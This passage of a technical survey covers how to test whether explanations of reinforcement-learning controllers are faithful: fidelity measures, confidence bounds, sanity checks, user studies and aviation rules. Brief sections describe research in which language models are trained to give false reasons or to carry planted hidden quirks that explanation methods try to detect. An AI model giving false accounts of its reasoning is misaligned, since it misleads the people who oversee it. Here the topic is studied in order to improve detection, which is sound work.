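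A wrong prediction doesn't always mean that the explanation misdescribes the controller. If runs from 1 m incur a total penalty of 3.4 instead of the predicted 2, the controller's own estimate may still be 2 and simply be wrong for that road. An explanation such as "the vehicle is being careful" makes no prediction until someone specifies what a careless vehicle would do differently.

An engineer who finds errors at large offsets can reasonably narrow the claim to small offsets. But the narrower claim then needs to be tested on new states, because the engineer chose its limits to fit the old ones.

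An imitator that closely matches a controller on recorded states may still behave differently when it runs the system. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error when it controls the system can exceed its error on the expert's records by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run, even if the system quickly damps out disturbances. The result covers smooth, deterministic imitators that learn only from the records, and it no longer applies if the records are spread widely enough over the states. In Lunar Lander, a linear regression that Qian and colleagues fitted to a PPO controller made small errors that accumulated until the lander crashed. The decision tree that always steered in the correct direction but made the lane vehicle swing back and forth is a milder example.

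Changing the supposed cause of a decision can contradict a convincing saliency map, as it did when researchers moved the bricks and enemies in Atari games. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports a similar mismatch for two controllers of a simulated robot arm. One controller's saliency map was bright around a distracting object, and the other's hardly marked it. The performance of both fell by more than 70% when the object was present, although the maps implied that it would disturb only one.

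Repeating the test shows which details of an explanation the logged data support. If half of the repetitions produce a tree that splits on sensor 1 and the other half produce a tree that splits on sensor 2, the data do not support a claim about either sensor. Retraining the controller with a new seed is a different test, because it produces a new controller that may really work differently.

### Five measures and what they miss

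In the earlier lane change from 4 m, a limiter caps every correction at 1 m. Suppose an engineer treats the limit as part of the controller and explains the whole as u = -0.5x. This explanation is exact for offsets up to 2 m, but from 4 m it predicts offsets of 4, 2 and 1 m, while the vehicle goes through 4, 3, 2 and 1 m. The engineer tests the explanation on 1,000 states from normal driving, of which 990 are within 2 m of the centre line, five are at 3 m and five are at 4 m.

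| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of equal actions | Percentage of states in which the two commands agree, within a stated tolerance | 99% |
| Action error | Average difference between the two commands | 0.75 cm |
| Trajectory distance | Gap between the two runs at each step, from the same start | Up to 1 m |
| Difference in return | Gap between the total rewards or costs of the two runs | 32 instead of 37 |
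| Accuracy on unseen decisions | Percentage of new decisions that a reader of the explanation predicts correctly | 99% overall, 0% at 3 m and 4 m |

The share of equal actions looks excellent because lane changes are rare. If one action is very common, a rule that always chooses it will score well, so the engineer should report that rule's score too. This measure also counts an error of 1 cm outside the tolerance the same as an error of 1 m.

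A high overall match between rules and controller can hide poor agreement on rare actions. Terra and colleagues also extracted rules for the MountainCar simulation. With two levels per input, the rules matched the controller in 87.9% of states, but the average match across the three actions was only 62.7%, possibly because the rules almost never chose the rarest action. With five levels, both figures were 91.6%. With seven levels, the rules matched the controller in 89.0% of states, slightly more than with two, but performed much worse in the simulation, scoring -87.5 compared with -69.7 on a scale where -100 means failure.

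The action error averages 0.75 cm but is a metre at the start of every lane change. The average doesn't show this, or whether errors cancel out. Errors in alternating directions would largely cancel, unlike the constant 2 cm error that left the vehicle off-centre in its lane in an earlier example.

Trajectory distance reveals the problem with lane changes, but averaging it over a long run can hide the problem again. Both runs end at the centre line, so over 100 steps the average gap is only 3 cm. The engineer should therefore report the largest gap as well. Both runs also need the same gusts, or the measured gap will partly reflect differences in the weather. In an unstable system, a tiny error in a good explanation can grow into a large gap.

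Two controllers can have the same return and still drive very differently. A lane controller with a gain of 1/3 and one with a gain of 5/7 both have a total cost of 2.2 from a starting offset of 1 m, although the second steers more than twice as hard. Their costs are also equal from every other starting offset. Return is useful for deciding whether a surrogate could replace the controller, but it is weak evidence that the surrogate describes it.

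Accuracy in predicting unseen decisions can test both text and formula explanations, but the result depends on the reader. A reader may misunderstand a true explanation, or predict the controller's decisions correctly without using the explanation.

### When two measures disagree

Suppose a drone brakes at 80% strength if either of two distance sensors detects an obstacle, and adds another 20% if it is flying fast. The drone is now flying fast and both sensors detect an obstacle, so it brakes at full strength. According to one explanation, the reason is sensor 1, and according to another, it is the speed.

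Two common tests can lead to different conclusions about which explanation is better. One keeps only the input that the explanation names and blanks the others. A drone brakes at 80% with only sensor 1 and at 20% with only its speed reading, so sensor 1 is the better explanation by this test. The other test blanks only the named input. The drone still brakes fully without sensor 1 but brakes at 80% without the speed reading, so speed is the better explanation by this test.

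In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call these tests sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can disagree with a third measure, which checks whether an attribution predicts how much the output changes. They conclude that the choice of measure must be justified by what the explanation claims and how people will use it. An engineer should keep only the named input to find out what was enough to make the drone brake, and remove that input to find out which sensor failure would weaken the braking.

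### How many tests are enough

Suppose an explanation agrees with the controller in all of 1,000 independent tests. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of this result is (1 - p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So p could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same calculation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n cases without one, the upper limit is about 3/n, if n is greater than 30.

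A controller that makes 50 decisions per second makes 3,000 per minute, so a rate of 0.3% would mean nine disagreements a minute. To rule out an average of more than one per hour, the engineer would need about 540,000 independent tests without a disagreement.

Successive control steps are not independent. At 50 decisions per second, 1,000 steps cover only 20 seconds, and the offset hardly changes from one step to the next. If the explanation is right at one step, it will almost certainly be right at the next, so 20 seconds on a straight road may provide little more evidence than a single test. Counting whole runs with separately chosen starting conditions is safer. If the 1,000 steps come from ten such runs, the upper limit on the share of runs that contain a disagreement is 26%.

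Disagreements can cluster for the same reason. A disagreement rate of 0.3% could mean a wrong prediction every few seconds, or 11 consecutive seconds of wrong predictions once an hour. If those 11 seconds fall during an emergency, the explanation is wrong when people most need it.

The limit also applies only to the mix of states in the test. If one state in 10,000 is close to failure, a random sample of 1,000 states has a 90% chance of including none. The engineer should therefore collect such states separately, for example by starting a simulator from them, and report those results separately. If 300 independent tests near failure show no disagreement, the upper limit on the disagreement rate for those states is 1%.

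### Scrambled controllers

An explanation may score well and still have little to do with the controller, so the method that produced it needs testing too. A simple test is to replace the controller's learned weights with random ones and compare the explanations before and after. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for image classifiers, randomizing the weights either throughout the network or in one layer at a time. If the explanations barely change, they can't depend much on what the network learned.

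For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient explanation consists of the two weights, so it changes whenever they do. A language model that explains a car's behavior might fail the test of whether its explanation changes with the controller. If it still writes that the car slows down to protect a pedestrian when the controller steers at random, the text comes from the scene and general knowledge of driving.

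*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) tested whether saliency maps for game-playing controllers depend on the learned weights. For one method, changing how importance was calculated made the maps depend much more strongly on the weights. The study also compared each method with random maps by starting from a disturbed image and restoring the parts the map marked as most important first. In one version of this test, every method scored worse than random maps in two games, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Results also depended on how the researchers disturbed the image, so a poor score may partly reflect the test.

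Passing the scrambling test is only a minimum requirement. A method that always reported twice the true gain would pass, because its answer changes with the controller. Another useful test is to apply the method to working controllers that differ in a known way. The lane controllers trained on dry and wet roads have gains of 0.5 and 0.59, so a method that reports the same gain for both has missed the difference.

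### Controllers with known reasons

An engineer can check whether an explanation method is correct by applying it to a controller whose decision rule is already known. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) calls this a White Box Check and suggests transparent models such as decision trees. The lane controller u = -0.5x₁ would also work. It does not use sensor 2, so a method that attributes half the steering to sensor 2 is wrong.

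A handwritten formula may be much easier to explain than a neural network. The engineer could instead train a network to imitate the formula, but the two sensors must give different readings in the training data. Otherwise the network could learn to use either sensor, and the engineer would no longer know which one it uses.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale with language models. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten inputs. Each model learned its own decision tree, which used one to four of the inputs. Some models also learned to give their true reasons, and others to give false ones that named only irrelevant inputs.

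A larger language model was then given ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one explanation method, and prompted to infer the rule. Another language model applied the inferred rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly, with margins of error of about two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in giving reasons | Trained to give true reasons | Trained to give false reasons |
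|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's written reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

True written reasons helped more than any method based on the models' internals, while false ones slightly reduced accuracy. The gradient methods helped whether the written reasons were true, false or missing. The sparse features didn't help.

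For the hardest rules, prediction accuracy didn't show which methods better identified the relevant inputs. When the tree used four inputs, every language-model method predicted between 56% and 61% of decisions correctly, while always giving the more common answer could score up to 60%. But relevance patching was much better at identifying which inputs mattered, scoring 57% on a measure that penalises both missing and irrelevant inputs, compared with 34% for the ten decisions alone. An explanation can thus name the right inputs and still not help a reader predict decisions if the reader doesn't know the thresholds.

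These models learned their rules from examples, not by reinforcement learning. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that how a model learns a behavior can strongly affect whether explanation methods find it. The researchers used seven training methods to give 61 small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how well four explanation methods found the quirks varied widely with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards.

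A method that finds planted reasons may therefore do worse on reasons that arose naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that a model with a planted behavior shows it reliably and remains as capable as the original model. For a vehicle, planting the reason during reinforcement learning would be more realistic. An engineer could feed random noise into sensor 2 throughout training, so the controller gains nothing by using it. Freezing the sensor afterwards would show whether the controller had learned to ignore it.

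### Predicting a controller's decisions in Crafter

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) test explanations of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Their benchmark uses Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three controllers with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one loses reward for attacking monsters. Two of them may choose the same action in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain their choices.

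The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a controller, a game state and a question, such as "Why does the model collect wood?" An explanation method answers the question in text. A language model, called the reader, then uses the answer to write five predictions. Each prediction gives a change to the game state and the action the controller will take after it. Software tests each prediction by making the change and running the controller, so the reader doesn't judge its own predictions. The score is the share of predictions that are correct.

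| Source of the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 |
| Language model that uses the tools freely | 0.18 |
| Language model that uses the tools in a fixed order | 0.17 |
| The same, with a verification step | 0.46 |

In the verification step, the language model splits its draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones on the controller. For example, if the draft claims that the controller made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the language model can remove the iron from the game state and see whether the action changes. It can run up to three such tests per claim. It then removes or rewrites claims that fail, and omits or qualifies those it couldn't settle.

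Verification also lets the language model rewrite its answer, which might have improved the score by itself. To check this, Kim and colleagues had the model reconsider and rewrite the same drafts without testing anything, which made no difference. When they scored these versions together, the verified explanations scored 0.22 higher (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28), so the improvement did not come from rewriting. The comparison doesn't show that the tests had to target specific claims, because no version received the same number of untargeted experiments.

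The verified explanations scored only 0.40 in this second round, although their text had not changed. The reader wrote new predictions, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little. With a smaller reader model, the score fell to 0.28 but was still the highest, ahead of 0.17 for the raw tool output.

More than half of the predictions were wrong even with verification. The reader also derives the tests from the explanation's text, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests, and a higher score, than one that describes a whole strategy. A verified explanation can also report what the controller did after a particular change, and the reader may reuse that change as a prediction. In a separate test on tables of data, Kim and colleagues gave copied changes less credit, but the Crafter score counts every correct prediction equally. Testing every explanation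 on the same fixed set of changes would avoid both problems.

Fluency did not indicate accuracy. Every method that used a language model scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency and for relevance to the question, including the one with no access to the controller.

### When the reader guesses

A language model may predict a controller's decisions from general knowledge, whatever the explanation contains. The score of 0.14 without tools suggests that general knowledge helps little in Crafter. But in the test on tables, the language model without tools scored 0.74, slightly more than the 0.70 for verified explanations. That test used models that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending from well-known datasets, and a random explanation would score about 0.5.

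Kim and colleagues then removed the most important input from each dataset and retrained the models. The score without tools fell to 0.60 in their results table, or 0.68 in their text, while verified explanations scored 0.71. A language model that relies on general knowledge still predicts that blood glucose affects the output of a diabetes model that no longer receives it.

The usual remedy is to measure how much the explanation adds:

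gain = accuracy with the explanation - accuracy without it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures the effect of explanations by training one reader model with them and another without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people and language models predict a model's behavior before and after they see the explanation.

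The gain can be small even when an explanation is good, because a reader that can already guess the answer has little reason to use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test cases, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, readers scored above 0.7 with only the task description and the names of the classes. They must therefore have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Explanations added little to these scores.

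Hiding the class names creates another problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing that "Class 0" means "surgeon". Poché and colleagues built an explanation that only revealed the class names, and it scored higher than every real method. They recommend including such an explanation as a control, using several reader models, and testing on more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

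For a controller, the equivalent is to test states where it does something an outsider would not expect. Almost anyone can guess that the lane vehicle steers towards the centre line, so every explanation would get a perfect score if readers were asked only for the direction. Asking them for the command at 3 m would be more informative, because a reader who knows only u = -0.5x would answer -1.5, while one who also knows about the limit would correctly answer -1.

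## Giving explanations to the people who must act on them

In the earlier lane change from 4 m, the limiter lets the vehicle move only 1 m in the first step. A remote operator, an engineer and an assessor need different explanations of this event. The operator has seconds to decide whether to take over. The engineer may spend the next day finding out whether the slow response is a fault. The assessor, who approves vehicles or investigates accidents, has to judge whether the vehicle behaves acceptably in all the conditions it is meant for.

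| Reader | Decision | Form | Detail | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What to repair or retrain | Logs, Q-values, a fitted model, a simulator | Everything, including the action before and after the limiter | Hours to weeks |
| Operator | Whether to intervene | One line or a simple display | What the vehicle will do next, and whether tests cover this situation | Seconds |
| Assessor | Whether to approve, or what caused an accident | Written claims, each with its evidence | Test conditions, failures, error rates, software versions | Weeks to months |

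The operator only needs to know that the limiter is active and that the vehicle will be within 1 m of the centre after three steps. Reading the gain and the Q-values would take time and probably wouldn't change the operator's decision.

The AI guidance of EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, also distinguishes explanations for development and post-flight analysis from explanations during operation. For assessors, the case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* makes explainability an assurance goal, a claim that developers have to support with evidence. The agent learned with PPO in a British research project that includes the air traffic service NATS.

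### Can people tell what a controller is trying to do?

User studies in this field have mostly asked people to predict a controller's next action. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to identify the controller's goal, which is closer to what an engineer would ask. They trained four controllers to play Ms. Pacman, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. The 100 participants, recruited online, saw game situations with an explanation and chose one of the four goals. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

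| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the controller's play from a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Text describing the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

The video was clearly the most useful, but no control group watched an ordinary recording of the game, so the result may mainly show that watching a controller for a few seconds helps. The score for the reward chart depends heavily on one goal. In 50.5% of cases, participants recognised the controller that tried to lose a life, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. They averaged about 30% on the other three controllers.

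Participants' ratings poorly reflected what they had understood. They rated the next-action text almost as highly as the video but answered correctly about half as often with the text. The reward chart had the lowest rating and the second-highest accuracy. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 47% of their answers, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and Towers and colleagues did not check whether participants were paying attention during the questions, so clearer instructions might raise the scores. But Towers and colleagues report that two studies from 2023, which also used controllers trained on different rewards, found the same combination of low accuracy and high confidence. User studies were rare at that time, and a review they cite found them in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable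 reinforcement learning.

Qian and Zhao tested a different skill in their study of SILVER, the method that fits a readable model to states chosen with Shapley values. They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a decision tree and four situations from Ms. Pacman, and asked which action the tree would choose in each. They measured accuracy and response time, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method improves human understanding and trust, but the study can't establish an improvement because it had no comparison group without the tree.

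The task also required very little understanding of the game. A typical step was to check whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, which anyone can do without knowing what feature 12 means. A perfect score would show that people can follow the tree, but not that they can predict the network it imitates.

Qian and colleagues later used the same design with 50 participants and a new tree. However, the four questions they list give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. Those features appear in the older tree, but the new one starts by testing feature 13, so it is unclear which tree the participants used.

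### Satisfaction and trust

Many researchers ask people how well they understood an explanation, which is easier than testing their understanding. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated explanations based on causal graphs on six statements about understanding and trust, and the average ratings were between 4.00 and 4.75. One statement was that they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves, but only a count of correct predictions would show whether they could. The sample may also have been very small, since all six averages are consistent with eight raters.

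*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three designs for a robot's explanations and concluded that balancing detail and clarity works best for both satisfaction and trust. The evidence is weaker for trust than for satisfaction. After correction for multiple comparisons, the preferred design was significantly more useful and satisfying than one of the others (p = 0.046), but the differences in how dependable the robot seemed (p = 0.134) and how appropriate its information was (p = 0.091) were not significant.

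Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people are more satisfied with useful explanations than with empty ones. They had 189 people choose the best ages to start claiming a US state pension. After each of ten practice tasks, one group received explanations of what made an age the best choice, another received empty explanations that added no information, and a third received none. Everyone then completed ten more tasks without help.

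The group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the group given empty ones (p = 0.0025) and earned higher accuracy bonuses than either other group. It also made smaller errors than the group given no explanations, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Empty explanations did not help people do better than no explanations, yet participants found them as satisfying as the useful ones. The task involved no learned controller, but there is little reason to expect satisfaction to be a better measure of usefulness when the subject is harder.

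### When a convincing explanation is wrong

Empty explanations can also make people rely more on a system. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment in which empty explanations raised trust in a system for recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did. In another, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it came with an empty explanation than with none. But in a third, empty explanations increased trust only if people thought a human had written them.

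This evidence for the danger is indirect, because the explanations were empty rather than false and none of these people had to supervise a faulty vehicle. But if empty explanations make people agree more with a system, false explanations that match what they see could plausibly do the same.

Suppose the operator of the lane vehicle has learned from an explanation that the vehicle halves its distance from the centre at every step. After the lane change, the vehicle has to be within 1 m of the centre in two steps to avoid a parked truck. The operator expects it to manage this and does not intervene. Because of the limiter, the vehicle is still 2 m from the centre after two steps and hits the truck. The explanation was correct in almost all earlier driving, so experience would have strengthened the operator's trust in it.

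Engineers can attach the tested range and error to every explanation. If an explanation came with the limit "up to 2 m from the centre", the operator would know not to rely on it at 4 m. However, a busy operator may overlook the limit, so it is safer for the software to check whether the vehicle's current state is within the tested range and, if it isn't, show a warning instead of the explanation.

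A range can also omit the condition that matters. On a wet road, an offset of 1 m is within the 2 m limit, but the vehicle moves only half as far as expected. The software can check for this by comparing the predicted offset with the next measured one. Suppose gusts have a standard deviation of 10 cm and the software warns when the difference exceeds 20 cm. At an offset of 1 m, it would warn on about 69% of wet steps and 5% of dry ones. At 0.5 m, it would warn on only 23% of wet steps.

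An experiment could test whether people rely less on an explanation where it fails if they know the range in which it holds. Researchers could give one group the explanation alone and another the explanation with its range, then count how often each group intervenes when the controller is wrong and when it is right. Both counts matter because a warning that made people take over all the time would not be an improvement.

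### What the rules require

European aviation does not yet have specific requirements for explaining learned controllers, only guidance and proposals. EASA (2026) summarised the position for a conference of aviation authorities in September. Issue 02 of its AI Concept Paper, from March 2024, contains guidance on explainability for systems that assist people or act under their oversight. Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent. EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August.

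EASA is also preparing binding rules. In November 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's trade press article *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA's terms of reference list makers of unmanned aircraft among those affected, so the rules could matter for learned drone controllers.

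EASA's summary calls for users, organisations and authorities to have the information they need to understand a system's purpose, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that suits the safety and operational context, but it does not prescribe an explanation method. It also warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Authorities should ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal situations. An explanation that takes a minute to read would not meet that standard if the operator has two seconds to override the controller.

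The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. The requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2 include automatic logging, enough transparency for the organisations that use a system to interpret its output, and oversight by people who are aware of the risk of relying on it too much. These requirements affect aircraft and cars indirectly. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take them into account when it makes certain rules under aviation law, and Articles 107 and 109 do the same for the approval of road vehicles. EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to this part of the Act. These provisions do not clearly require an explanation for every command.

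Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* that a car should be able to explain its decisions in a way the people concerned can understand. They refer to the EU's data protection regulation and trustworthy AI guidelines. But the regulation concerns personal data and the guidelines are voluntary, so neither clearly obliges a manufacturer to explain why a car swerved.

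UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars to record when the system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator can use this record to find out when the manoeuvre began, but needs the controller's inputs and outputs to explain it. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) offers developers and auditors guidance on explainability, but its use is voluntary.

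### An explanation record for the lane vehicle

A short record can serve all three readers if each sees only the part they need. The example below is for an offset of 1 m on a dry road, and its test results are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Correct by 0.5 m towards the centre. The limiter did not change the command. |
| Reason | Within 2 m of the centre, the controller corrects half the offset at each step. |
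| Alternative rejected | Correct by the full 1 m. The Q-function gives a total cost of 3 instead of 2, because the extra effort outweighs the faster return. |
| Expected result | An offset of 0.5 m after this step. A difference of more than 0.2 m triggers a warning. |
| Tests passed | In 300 independent runs, every command was within 1 cm of the rule, so at 95% confidence at most 1% of such runs would contain a larger error. The fitted response to steering was 1.00 ± 0.04, which matches the Q-function. Freezing sensor 2 changed no command. |
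| Range | Offsets up to 2 m, dry road, sensor 1 working. Beyond 2 m, the limiter caps the correction at 1 m. |
| Not tested | Wet or icy roads, a fault in sensor 1. |
| Version | Checksum of the network file, software version, time of the sensor reading. |

The operator's display needs only "Correcting 0.5 m, within tested range". After the lane change, it would show "Outside tested range, correction limited to 1 m". *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) asked people whether they preferred a full explanation or one that contrasts the chosen action with an alternative. Such a survey could help decide whether operators should also see the rejected alternative, but testing their decisions would be more informative.

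An engineer can use the time and version to find the full log. An assessor can repeat the tests on the same network and check whether the 300 runs resemble the roads the vehicle will use. If the controller has no Q-function, the costs of the two actions must come from simulated runs, and the engineer should name the simulator in the record. Retraining changes the checksum, so a reader can tell that the old test results no longer apply.
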